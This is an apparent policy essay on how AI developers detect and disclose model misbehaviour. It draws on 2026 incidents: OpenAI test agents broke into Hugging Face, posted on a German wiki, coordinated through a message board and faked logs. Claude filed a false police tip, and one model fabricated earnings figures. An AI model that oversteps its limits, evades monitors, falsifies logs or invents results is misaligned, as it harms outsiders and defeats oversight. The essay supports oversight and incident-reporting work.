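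Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly when its leaders learned that its agents had hijacked a German website. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite two people who said that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while dealing with Hugging Face. In its public statement, OpenAI did not say what it had known or when.

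The visits from OpenAI's network suggest that some employees knew by 21 June. If so, the company acted within a day of looking at the site, then took 76 days to acknowledge the incident publicly. Almost all of the delay would then have been in telling people, the opposite of the Hugging Face case. The evidence is circumstantial, since a training run might have ended on 22 June for other reasons, but it seems more likely that an employee found the messages and stopped the agents.

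Reuters, citing four people, also reported that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at the wider pattern of agent activity, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, but that denial does not cover other colleagues. The company added that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that incident.

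On 28 July, OpenAI said publicly that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach, which it described as a compromise of a whole platform. That statement can be true even if staff knew about the wiki, because nobody has shown a comparable break-in there. But it gave readers no hint that agents had written thousands of messages on a stranger's website.

### Misbehaviour as a research finding

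OpenAI said it had stayed silent because it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to cover in publications such as system cards, the documents that accompany new models. It put the wiki in the same category as behaviour it had already described in its coding agents. The Hugging Face attack had breached the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it as a security incident and announced it the day after finding the link. OpenAI said it was changing its approach because misalignment had begun to affect the real world in new ways, and it promised a reporting framework, which it published later that month.

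This distinction has some merit. Models often cheat on their tasks during training, and most cases affect nobody outside the company, so an urgent notice about each one would make the serious ones easy to miss. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also accepts that the two cases differed.

The wiki's moderator first noticed the edits on 2 June and spent part of that month deleting pages while agents made backup copies. The researchers publicly named the likely source 94 days after the moderator noticed the edits. A system card, which is published for researchers when a model is ready, would not have helped the moderator. On 5 September, OpenAI said it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways.

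Experts also disagree about whether the wiki was a security incident. The researchers found signs that agents had tried to tamper with the website itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that. The developer should not decide alone whether an incident counts as "research" or "security" if that decision determines whether an outsider hears about it in a day or in months.

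The researchers gave their report to Reuters before publication, and both refused to show it to OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company therefore could not respond meaningfully. The editing had stopped two months earlier, so there was less reason to warn the company first than with an unfixed software flaw. Withholding the report also prevented OpenAI from delaying the story, but it left the company no chance to correct mistakes or say whether similar agents were still active elsewhere.

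### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, the day before OpenAI's decisive alert, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model was already available to the public, but the tip came from Anthropic's activities, not a customer's.

Anthropic told the public on 9 October, 83 days later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The announcement covered several cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

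According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Two months from 18 July is 18 September, so the police probably heard before the public did, perhaps by three weeks.

The police's figure combines the time Anthropic took to find the tip with the time it then took to report it. These delays need different remedies. If Anthropic found the tip in September and called the police the next day, it needs better monitoring. If its staff had known about the tip since July, it needs a rule about whom to call. A developer that answers such a complaint should therefore publish both the date it found the tip and the date it reported it.

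Anthropic could call the impact minimal partly because the tip was marked as spam. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person. The wiki's moderator also treated the agents' messages as ordinary spam. Neither recipient could tell from the messages alone that a major developer had lost track of its model, so neither could report it. Hugging Face did much better, but it had security staff, an AI system for sorting alerts and more than 17,000 recorded actions to study.

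### What the authorities learned

American officials learned about these events mainly from the companies' public statements and the press. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states wrote to the company. They based their account on public reporting and linked to news stories and the two companies' posts.

The letter made three main demands:

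- preserve all records of the intrusion, of earlier unauthorised access by any OpenAI model, and of safety concerns about testing
- make sure that no employee suffers for reporting unlawful or harmful activity
- stop all tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking

The first demand was broad enough to cover most of what happened before July. But a duty to keep records doesn't require anyone to hand them over, and the public heard about the wiki from the researchers a month later. The third demand would have a drawback, because developers use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI had already blocked the test behind the intrusion and was keeping it disabled, so the disagreement was about when and how such testing could resume.

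After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said in September that the company had refused to answer. New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had told the EU what it withheld from Congress. Outsiders can't tell without knowing when OpenAI reported to the European Commission, because it may have done so only after Reuters called.

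California got further, because it could compel answers:

| Date in 2026 | What California did | Days since OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| September | The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces a formal investigation | 42 to 71 |
| 30 September | His office serves a subpoena, an order to supply evidence | 71 |
| 16 November | He sues OpenAI in San Francisco | 118 |

The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and should have foreseen the attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. By those figures, the public had heard of at most about a third of them.

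The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The figure of 80 is worth taking seriously because, according to the state, it came from OpenAI. But it is hard to interpret, because "lost control" could describe an agent that opened a forbidden web page as well as one that broke into another company. The complaint describes some serious cases besides Hugging Face, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. The state apparently doesn't know how serious the rest were.

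California is asking for court orders, repayment of improper gains and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000, but it could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests and monitors its models would probably matter more than the money.

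In September, before the lawsuit, OpenAI's spokesperson responded to similar criticism by telling Reuters that the company had acted in good faith, worked with outside experts and disclosed relevant incidents. By that standard, OpenAI decides which incidents are relevant. Anyone who wanted to check its decisions would need a date, a description and a list of affected parties for each of the 50 or more incidents that the public has not heard about.

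## Inside the developer: who hears before any outsider

Nobody outside a developer can get a notice until someone inside has recognised the failure and feels free to report it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, OpenAI's agents had been using an internal message board since 12 May 2026, but the staff who noticed such boards over the following weeks did not recognise the danger.

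### From an alert to someone who can stop the model

Companies differ in the details, but a warning has to get through roughly five steps.

1. Someone or something detects a sign. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, lists automated monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press as possible sources. OpenAI also has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and judge whether the chatbot did something wrong.
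2. A person on call decides whether the alert could be real.
3. If so, that person saves the logs and calls specialists who can tell a misbehaving model from an intruder or a software bug.
4. Someone with the authority stops the model, or at least the task it is working on.
5. A named person works out who outside the company needs to know, and tells them.

The second step is hard because most alerts are false. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, while a real case occurs once every ten days. The on-call staff will dismiss about 1,000 false alerts for each real one, and may well dismiss the real one too. A second monitor that rejected 95% of the false alerts would leave only 50 of them, but it might also reject the real case.

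OpenAI has shown that it can stop a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that its tests had missed. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and a monitor that follows a whole series of actions. Chief executive Sam Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks quoted by the blog thezvi, that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run because its models were misaligned.

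Pauses like these can wait for a meeting, but stopping an agent inside another company's network can't. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took about five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests. The person on call should be able to pause an internal test without asking anyone, because a mistaken pause wastes only some computing time. Switching off a product that hospitals or banks depend on can itself do harm, so that decision may need a senior manager who can be reached at night.

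### The first person to call

A developer can send a suspicious alert to any of four groups first.

| First to hear | Advantage | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Security responders | On duty at all hours and able to cut off access | Treating a misbehaving model as an ordinary intruder or software flaw |
| Alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend | Able to interpret the model's reasoning and repeat the behaviour | Treating an event that affects outsiders as a research finding |
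| Lawyers | Know the reporting deadlines | Narrowing the inquiry to limit the company's liability |
| Executives | Able to stop any model | Giving too much weight to a launch or to the company's reputation |

OpenAI seems to have made the first two mistakes in 2026, with the hacked server in July and then with the German wiki. The evidence on lawyers is mixed. Legal advisers reportedly resisted a wider inquiry at OpenAI, though the company denies that its legal team did. Cruise's top lawyer, by contrast, pushed for fuller disclosure.

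A security responder and an alignment researcher should probably hear first, together, because each can correct the other's likely mistake. Lawyers should hear within hours, since some legal deadlines are as short as a day, but they should not run the technical inquiry. A company can often withhold its communications with lawyers from courts and regulators, so engineers should keep a separate, factual log of what they saw and when. Executives need to know early too, but nobody should have to wait for them before pausing a test.

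### OpenAI's misalignment reports

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI adopted a procedure for telling the public about misbehaving models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how it works.

1. Any employee may flag a suspected case.
2. The safety and alignment teams review it and choose one of three tracks: "ready for disclosure", "minor investigation" or "larger investigation".
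3. OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12.
4. A larger investigation has no fixed period. OpenAI expects to use this track mainly for complex cases that involve third parties.
5. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Security, legal duties or an agreement to keep a software flaw secret can delay the details.
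6. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case, but is overruled, can appeal to senior leadership.

If reviewers choose a track on Monday 1 March 2027 and the days run from then, a ready case will be public by 9 March and a minor one by 17 March. That is about as fast as California's 15-day limit for confidential reports, and OpenAI's promise covers many events that the law does not.

The track for larger investigations is the weak point because it is the only one without a deadline. The Hugging Face intrusion and the German wiki both involved third parties, so OpenAI could have put both on that track. Extra time is reasonable when early publication could help attackers or expose a victim's data, but the third party needs to hear soonest. With a separate deadline for telling affected parties privately, OpenAI could take longer to prepare the public account.

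*Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the six cases OpenAI published with the procedure all came from unreleased research models or training runs. In one, a model writing summaries of its own work so that it could continue a long task included instructions to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model found someone's leaked access key on the code-sharing site GitHub, used it to look for earnings figures and, when that failed, made the figures up.

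In the earliest event, in October 2025, a model uploaded data to a public file-hosting service, and OpenAI published the case 11 months later. OpenAI described the six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, so its staff may not have noticed the upload until the spring. A publication deadline doesn't shorten the delay before staff notice an event.

The main criticism is that OpenAI alone decides what to publish. Appeals go no higher than its own leaders, and outsiders such as the wiki's moderator cannot appeal. OpenAI says it favours disclosure when a case's significance is uncertain. It also says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, an admission that the present criteria depend on judgement. California alleges that most of OpenAI's incidents remain undisclosed, which is a reason to check how it selects the ones it publishes.

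OpenAI could answer part of this criticism by publishing how many cases employees flag, how many are on each track and how many it rejects. If staff flagged 90 cases in a quarter and the company published 12, readers would know to ask about the other 78. An outside assessor could then read a sample of those.

OpenAI has also said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that the company had already signed one, the EU's Code of Practice. Both are partly right, because the Code's categories don't fit misbehaviour without victims well.

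### Company incident plans

The misalignment procedure is voluntary. OpenAI handles its legal reporting duties under a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which the *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises. Staff assess whether an event counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the relevant teams. Response teams contain the incident and investigate its cause, scope and effects. The company then assesses whether it must report the incident to an authority or should contact anyone else.

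A third plan, for cybersecurity incidents, also covers some reportable events. The Hugging Face intrusion could have fallen under all three procedures, each run by a different group. One person therefore has to be responsible for an incident from the first alert and check every procedure. Otherwise, each group may assume that another has called the victim.

The *Framework* gives no internal time limits, such as an hour to rate severity. It also describes external reporting last, and that reporting uses information from the investigation and the repair. OpenAI promises to meet the legal deadlines, but staff who followed the steps strictly in order could easily miss a two-day limit. Staff should ask whether an event is reportable as soon as they rate its severity, and again when they learn more.

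Anthropic's and Google's published policies contain less about misbehaviour. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, committed the company to prepare procedures for pausing training and for handling severe jailbreaks and security incidents involving model weights, and to test those procedures with exercises. None of those scenarios closely matches Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

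The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework stated an aim to share information with governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Because that test depends on what a model can do, an incident involving a less capable model's misbehavior might never trigger it. Neither policy set a number of days for telling outsiders about such an incident.

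### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access inside a developer is similar to an employee's. The evaluator can learn of a failure while staff are still arguing about its cause, well before the company decides to tell a regulator.

Anthropic began one such arrangement in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools to six people from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

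Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove material from them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended significantly on it. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

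Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That assessment measured how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, which is unusually sensitive commercially, so an incident report might need fewer redactions. But reports of incidents in unreleased models can also reveal trade secrets, so an agreement should list facts that the company may never redact, such as the date, what the model did to outsiders and whom it affected.

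OpenAI announced a broader but looser arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its own reports | Each assessor publishes independently |
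| What the company can do | Require redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Scope and delays matter most for incidents. The outside review of the Hugging Face breach missed the early warnings because its scope was too narrow. An assessor who covers a single model may not hear about another model misbehaving at the same company. A delay could also let the company's own version of events circulate first.

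Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that embedded evaluators "report incidents", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

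Gyges is right about authority, since a bank supervisor has the state's power behind it and METR can only publish or leave. His point about staffing may become less important, since METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The social ties are a problem when evaluators have to judge a friend's work. But someone who hears early mostly has to pass on a date and a plain description of what happened, and the ties matter less for that.

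Evaluators can also leak information. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several developers is still an attractive target, so it should leave raw logs on each developer's own computers where possible.

Access alone does not guarantee early warning. Six people cannot read every message in a large company, and they may not know which ones matter. A developer that wants its evaluators to hear early should put them on the list that receives serious alerts.

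### The October dismissals

Evaluators also rely on employees who will speak to them frankly. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact there.

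OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that these breaches had destroyed trust. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but did not disclose the specifics. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

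The three researchers gave their own explanations.

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
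- Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and their joint letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

They also denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to *The Information*, a news site. In their letter of 8 October, they warned that the dismissals were frightening other employees and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end or restrict METR's work.

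Outsiders cannot tell which side is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and privacy may limit what it can say. The three explanations differ, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim of several violations but doesn't prove it. As for the letter's warning, OpenAI did not end its work with METR and named it among its assessors the next month. It is harder to know whether METR has less access than it would have had otherwise.

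Whoever is right, an employee who hears only that a colleague lost his job over how he spoke to an evaluator cannot know which remark was unacceptable. The safest response is to tell evaluators less, and they will not know what they have missed. OpenAI may protect itself in a dispute by not giving its reasons, but its silence makes this problem worse.

A developer can prevent some of this with written rules. The rules should list what staff may share with an evaluator without permission and name someone who can settle doubtful cases the same day. They should also state that an honest mistake will lead to correction rather than dismissal, as under "just culture" in aviation. If evaluators can search the logs themselves, they do not depend on one employee's willingness to take a risk.

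### Whistleblower channels

California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees who go around their managers when a warning is ignored. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its work creates a catastrophic risk which puts people's health or safety in specific and substantial danger.

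The law protects what these employees tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect what they tell evaluators, journalists or affected companies. A safety engineer at OpenAI who had warned Hugging Face directly, without permission, could not have relied on this part of SB 53.

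Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these employees, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly sharing may be fast enough for a gradual decline in safety standards, but it is far too slow for an agent that is out of control, since a warning sent in early January might not reach the directors until the end of March.

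OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) protects more people, including contractors and interns as well as employees, and covers any good-faith concern that the company's AI could cause harm. Staff can raise concerns with colleagues, with the Compliance team, or anonymously through a hotline called the Integrity Line. Compliance can refer a concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Staff may also go to a public authority without telling OpenAI first, and the policy names the California attorney general's hotline.

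But safety concerns get a weaker procedure than misconduct. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such times for safety concerns and states that their review is not a formal investigation. Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the decision can stand, even if the employee still thinks it is dangerous.

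The policy also treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and every outside authority it lists is a government body. An employee therefore needs OpenAI's permission to talk to METR but not to call the attorney general. After the October dismissals, a cautious employee might reasonably find that call safer than talking to an evaluator working in the same building.

In the EU, staff can report to national or EU authorities. If they go public, the law protects them only in limited cases, such as when an authority has failed to act in time, the public is in imminent danger, or someone might destroy the evidence.

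### Signs that the internal route is failing

No single measure shows that warnings are getting stuck, because each has an innocent explanation too.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Victims, users or journalists notice most incidents first | The effects appeared only on other companies' systems |
| Several teams close similar alerts without comparing them | The alerts really were unrelated |
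| Staff restart a test before anyone has explained the alert | They had found and removed the cause of a different problem |
| A larger share of reports is anonymous | The company has just advertised its hotline |
| Nobody appeals against a decision not to publish | The company publishes almost everything |
| Employees flag fewer cases after a dismissal | The models are behaving better |

Anonymous reports are a useful measure because companies can count them easily. *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore* (Keating, 2026) links their growth to job insecurity and fear of retaliation. Suppose a developer still receives 40 safety reports a quarter, but the number of anonymous ones rises from eight to 20. Half the reporters now withhold their names, up from a fifth. Investigators will find it harder to question them, and the total may fall next.

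A developer can also test the route. An embedded evaluator could plant a realistic warning, such as a log of an agent opening an outside website, without telling the on-call staff when. The evaluator would record when someone recognised the warning, when it reached a person who could stop the model, and when that person had a list of whom to notify. If the warning took two days to reach that person, a 24-hour legal deadline would have passed in a real emergency.

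## Working out the order for suspected model misbehaviour

Once a warning reaches someone who can stop the model, the developer still has to decide whom to call outside the company. Researchers have proposed different answers, partly because they have different failures in mind, from an attack on a power grid to a flaw that a researcher finds by testing a chatbot.

### The rival proposals

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, mainly because containing it may require powers a company lacks. If an AI system helped attackers bring down an electricity grid, for example, the agency could coordinate the grid companies and other parts of government. He also points to existing practice in the United States, where nuclear plants have between one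 and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report that an organism has escaped containment.

To define an incident, Ortega would have each developer write a "national security case" before releasing a model, arguing claim by claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Any event that weakens one of those claims is then reportable, even if it hurts nobody. Suppose one claim is that the model can't help someone without cybersecurity training attack an electricity substation. If staff find a user getting that help, they don't have to estimate the possible damage before reporting it.

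Developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case. His basic version covers only models that the public can already use, so it would probably have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, which came from an internal test.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers report harms and near misses to government, other developers and independent experts. Only government would see commercially sensitive details, such as current and upcoming training runs. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive them, which gives them a reason to join. But a company that stays out may keep running a model with a weakness its competitors know about, which puts its customers at risk.

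Arnold and Llerena put more weight on keeping the reporting burden low. Where fast reporting would interfere with containment, they would require only a simple notice at first, and a thorough report once the event is over or when officials ask for it. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, could have relaxed deadlines.

A fourth proposal, on who should receive and investigate reports, is that the EU's AI rules should borrow two principles from aviation: keep reporting separate from liability, and have an independent authority investigate. Ansari (2026) summarises this argument, made by Chatzipanagiotis, in *Beyond Training*, and adds that if the same body operates, regulates and investigates, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

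Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI developers should accept standard flaw reports from outside researchers and promise not to sue them, and that a central body should pass the reports to other affected companies. Telling the developer early makes sense when an outsider has found a weakness that nobody has exploited. But it does little when the developer's own staff discover misbehaviour, because the developer already knows.

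*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) sets out eight tests for when to involve other countries. Several concern the severity of the harm and whether it could spread. But a few events would trigger escalation at once, before anyone confirms harm, including a model helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. A developer that discovers a theft can't see what the thieves do with the weights, so by the time there is evidence of harm, it could be too late to prevent it.

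A developer can combine most of these ideas, for example by sending a regulator a few sentences within a day, giving an investigator the logs within a week and publishing a full account two months later. The harder disagreements are about how fast the first notice must be, whether near misses need one, and whether the recipient should be able to punish the sender.

### When the clock starts

Staff often can't establish within a day why a model did something, so the clock should start with an event they can observe. Five events would cover most of the known cases from 2026:

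- The model reaches a computer, network or account that it had no permission to use.
- It uses passwords or keys that nobody gave it.
- It disables or misleads its monitors, or falsifies a log.
- It contacts an outsider, or changes something an outsider owns, without an instruction to do so.
- Its weights leave the developer's control.

The reporting period would start when any employee sees evidence of one of these events, as it does for US device makers. The false police tip and the messages on the German wiki both fit the fourth item, and staff would not have to assess catastrophic risk in either case.

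Developers run hacking tests partly to see whether models can hack, so events inside a test's closed environment shouldn't count. But anything that crosses the boundary of that environment should count, whatever the test was for. California's exclusion depends on what behaviour the developer designed the test to elicit, which is easier to dispute than whether an agent got out.

### An order with deadlines

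The times below are judgements drawn from existing laws and the 2026 cases. Nobody has tested them for AI.

| Step | Latest time |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop the model's access and save the records | 1 hour after the first evidence |
| 2. Warn affected parties who can still protect themselves | As soon as staff identify them, and within 24 hours of doing so |
| 3. Send the regulator an initial notice | 24 hours after the first evidence |
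| 4. Warn suppliers and developers exposed to the same fault | 72 hours |
| 5. Give an independent investigator access | 5 days |
| 6. Publish a short notice, then a full report | 15 days, then 60 days |

The steps can overlap. Staff should write to the regulator on time even if they have not yet identified any affected party. The order matters most when one person has time for only one call.

### Contain the system and save the records

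The main choice is how much to stop. Pausing only the run that set off the alert disrupts little work, but other copies of the model may be doing the same thing. Pausing every copy is safer, but false alarms could keep interrupting research. A reasonable compromise is to pause every run of the same test and cut the model's internet access elsewhere. The test should then stay paused until someone outside the team that runs it can explain how the agents did what they did.

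That last condition takes the most time, and it is the most relevant to the events of July 2026. On 5 July OpenAI took its compromised software server offline, kept a copy of the server's storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Those were sound first steps, but OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days later, before the leaders of the response understood that the agents had been coordinating through a message board.

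Staff also need to look for what the agents left behind. On 19 July agents from a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in the server's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed these tools.

A record of an agent's final output is of little use, because the failure may have built up over hundreds of steps. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, say a full description may need to include the agent's permissions, the versions of its tools, what it read from and wrote to memory, and the messages it exchanged with other agents. They also warn that clocks in a distributed system may disagree, which can make it hard to tell which event came first.

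Investigators found that agents in the July incident had faked some activity logs, so staff should copy the records to storage that no agent can reach. If an agent is doing no immediate harm, saving its memory is worth a few minutes' delay before shutting it down. If it is inside another company's systems, staff should cut it off first, even if its memory is lost. The saved records may contain private data about outsiders, so the developer should limit who can read them.

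### Warn the people who can still protect themselves

Staff should search the records for every outside address, account and password that the agents used, then contact the owners. They need to tell the owners what to do, such as cancel an access token, but don't need to explain the model's behaviour.

The developer has to choose between warning people on a suspicion and waiting for proof. Waiting avoids needless alarm and spares the developer an embarrassing admission, but a late warning can do far more harm than a needless one. Suppose cancelling a token takes the owner one hour, while recovering from a break-in takes 500. If cancelling the token would prevent the break-in, the warning is worth sending whenever the chance of a break-in exceeds 1 in 500.

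An early call can also correct the victim's beliefs about the attacker. Hugging Face had already complained to law enforcement about an unknown attacker when OpenAI came forward, and it was unclear whether it would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Police will ask different questions if they know that a company's test went wrong than if they think they are looking for a criminal gang.

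Affected parties come before the regulator because they can usually act at once, without anyone's permission. A regulator may have to find an expert, open a file and consult a lawyer before it does anything.

### Send the regulator a short notice

Ortega suggests a brief form covering the events, their effects and what the developer has done about them. The form would be more useful if the developer also listed what it doesn't know and stated whether the model is still running and, if not, when the developer intends to restart it. On 6 July, for example, OpenAI could have written that agents in a hacking test had taken control of an internal server, that it had taken the server offline, that it did not know whether the agents had reached outside systems, and that it planned to resume testing the next day.

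The regulator would have a chance to object before the restart, though its approval would not be required. That chance is the main reason to prefer a 24-hour deadline to the relaxed timeline that Arnold and Llerena accept for such events. Their reasoning holds for the full report, which takes engineers away from containment. A hundred-word notice takes engineers very little time, and it loses most of its value if it arrives after the restart.

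Leaving the cause out of the first notice also answers most of the Frontier Model Forum's objection to short deadlines, because staff usually know what they saw long before they know why it happened. They should keep observations and guesses in separate paragraphs, and send every recipient a correction if an observation turns out to be wrong.

The full report can then answer the questions that Arnold and Llerena raise about the July break-in: how hard it was to escape the test environment, whether the prompts or rewards pushed the agents towards cheating, which safeguards the developer had switched off, and how long it took to regain control. The answers help a regulator judge whether the same thing could happen with a model that the public uses.

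### Warn developers who share the fault

The developer has to decide how much detail to give its competitors. They need enough to check their own systems, but too much may reveal trade secrets or explain how to repeat an attack. A description of the behaviour is often enough. For example, OpenAI could have warned other laboratories in July that its agents were using a shared software server to pass messages and get online. Any laboratory with a similar server could then have checked its own logs.

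Such a warning would have complemented the technical report that OpenAI sent on 6 July to JFrog, the maker of the server software. That report was prompt, but fixing the flaw it described would not have stopped the agents, which got out two days later through a separate flaw that nobody had known about. A warning about what the agents were trying to do would have applied to both flaws.

It makes sense to keep detailed research for companies that contribute their own, but urgent warnings should go to everyone exposed. A developer that has never shared anything may still run a model that can break into a hospital, and the hospital has no control over whether that developer shares. The Frontier Model Forum's channel could carry warnings to its pilot members, but other frontier developers, such as xAI, would need another route. The regulator could forward the warnings to them if the law allows.

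Agents that conspire to cheat on a test might fall under the Forum's category for worrying capabilities, which includes autonomy. The members should settle this before someone has to decide urgently during an incident.

### Bring in an independent investigator

Investigators should get a copy of the notice sent to the regulator, and access to the records within five days. Bringing them in before the failure is contained would involve more people without making anyone safer. But if they arrive after several weeks, staff may have rebuilt the systems and settled on one account of what happened.

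The investigator could be a public body with legal powers or an outside evaluator who works by agreement. No AI equivalent of the NTSB exists, so for now the realistic option is an evaluator such as METR. The developer controls the evaluator's access, but fixing the terms before any incident would partly address this. The investigation should cover the period from the first sign found anywhere in the company, and the regulator should be able to widen it. Under such terms, the outside review of the Hugging Face break-in would have covered May and June as well as the week of the attack.

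*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that investigations inside airlines and hospitals often take days or weeks, while national ones can take years. These industries also commonly keep the safety team entirely separate from operations and production pressures. AI developers could use both kinds of investigation, with a quick internal review to decide whether the model can run again and a slower outside one to work out why several safeguards failed together.

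### Publish in two stages

The first public notice should give the date, what the model did, what kinds of outsiders it affected and what they can do. The full report can follow within 60 days, or later if a security flaw is still open. Fifteen days is close to the 12 business days OpenAI has set itself for cases needing a minor investigation.

Some people would keep incident reports confidential so that companies are willing to send them. A private pilot who once had to report a mistake to NASA argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that confidential reports about AI must still produce public lessons. Arnold and Llerena similarly point out that in July, academics, sceptics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors all analysed the public facts and asked useful questions. A regulator with a few technical staff could not have gathered that much expertise in a week.

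The main objection to publicity is that it gives other people ideas, which is a reason to leave out working attack methods but not to hide the event. People who might copy the attack gain little from reading that agents broke out of a test through an unnamed piece of software.

### Near misses

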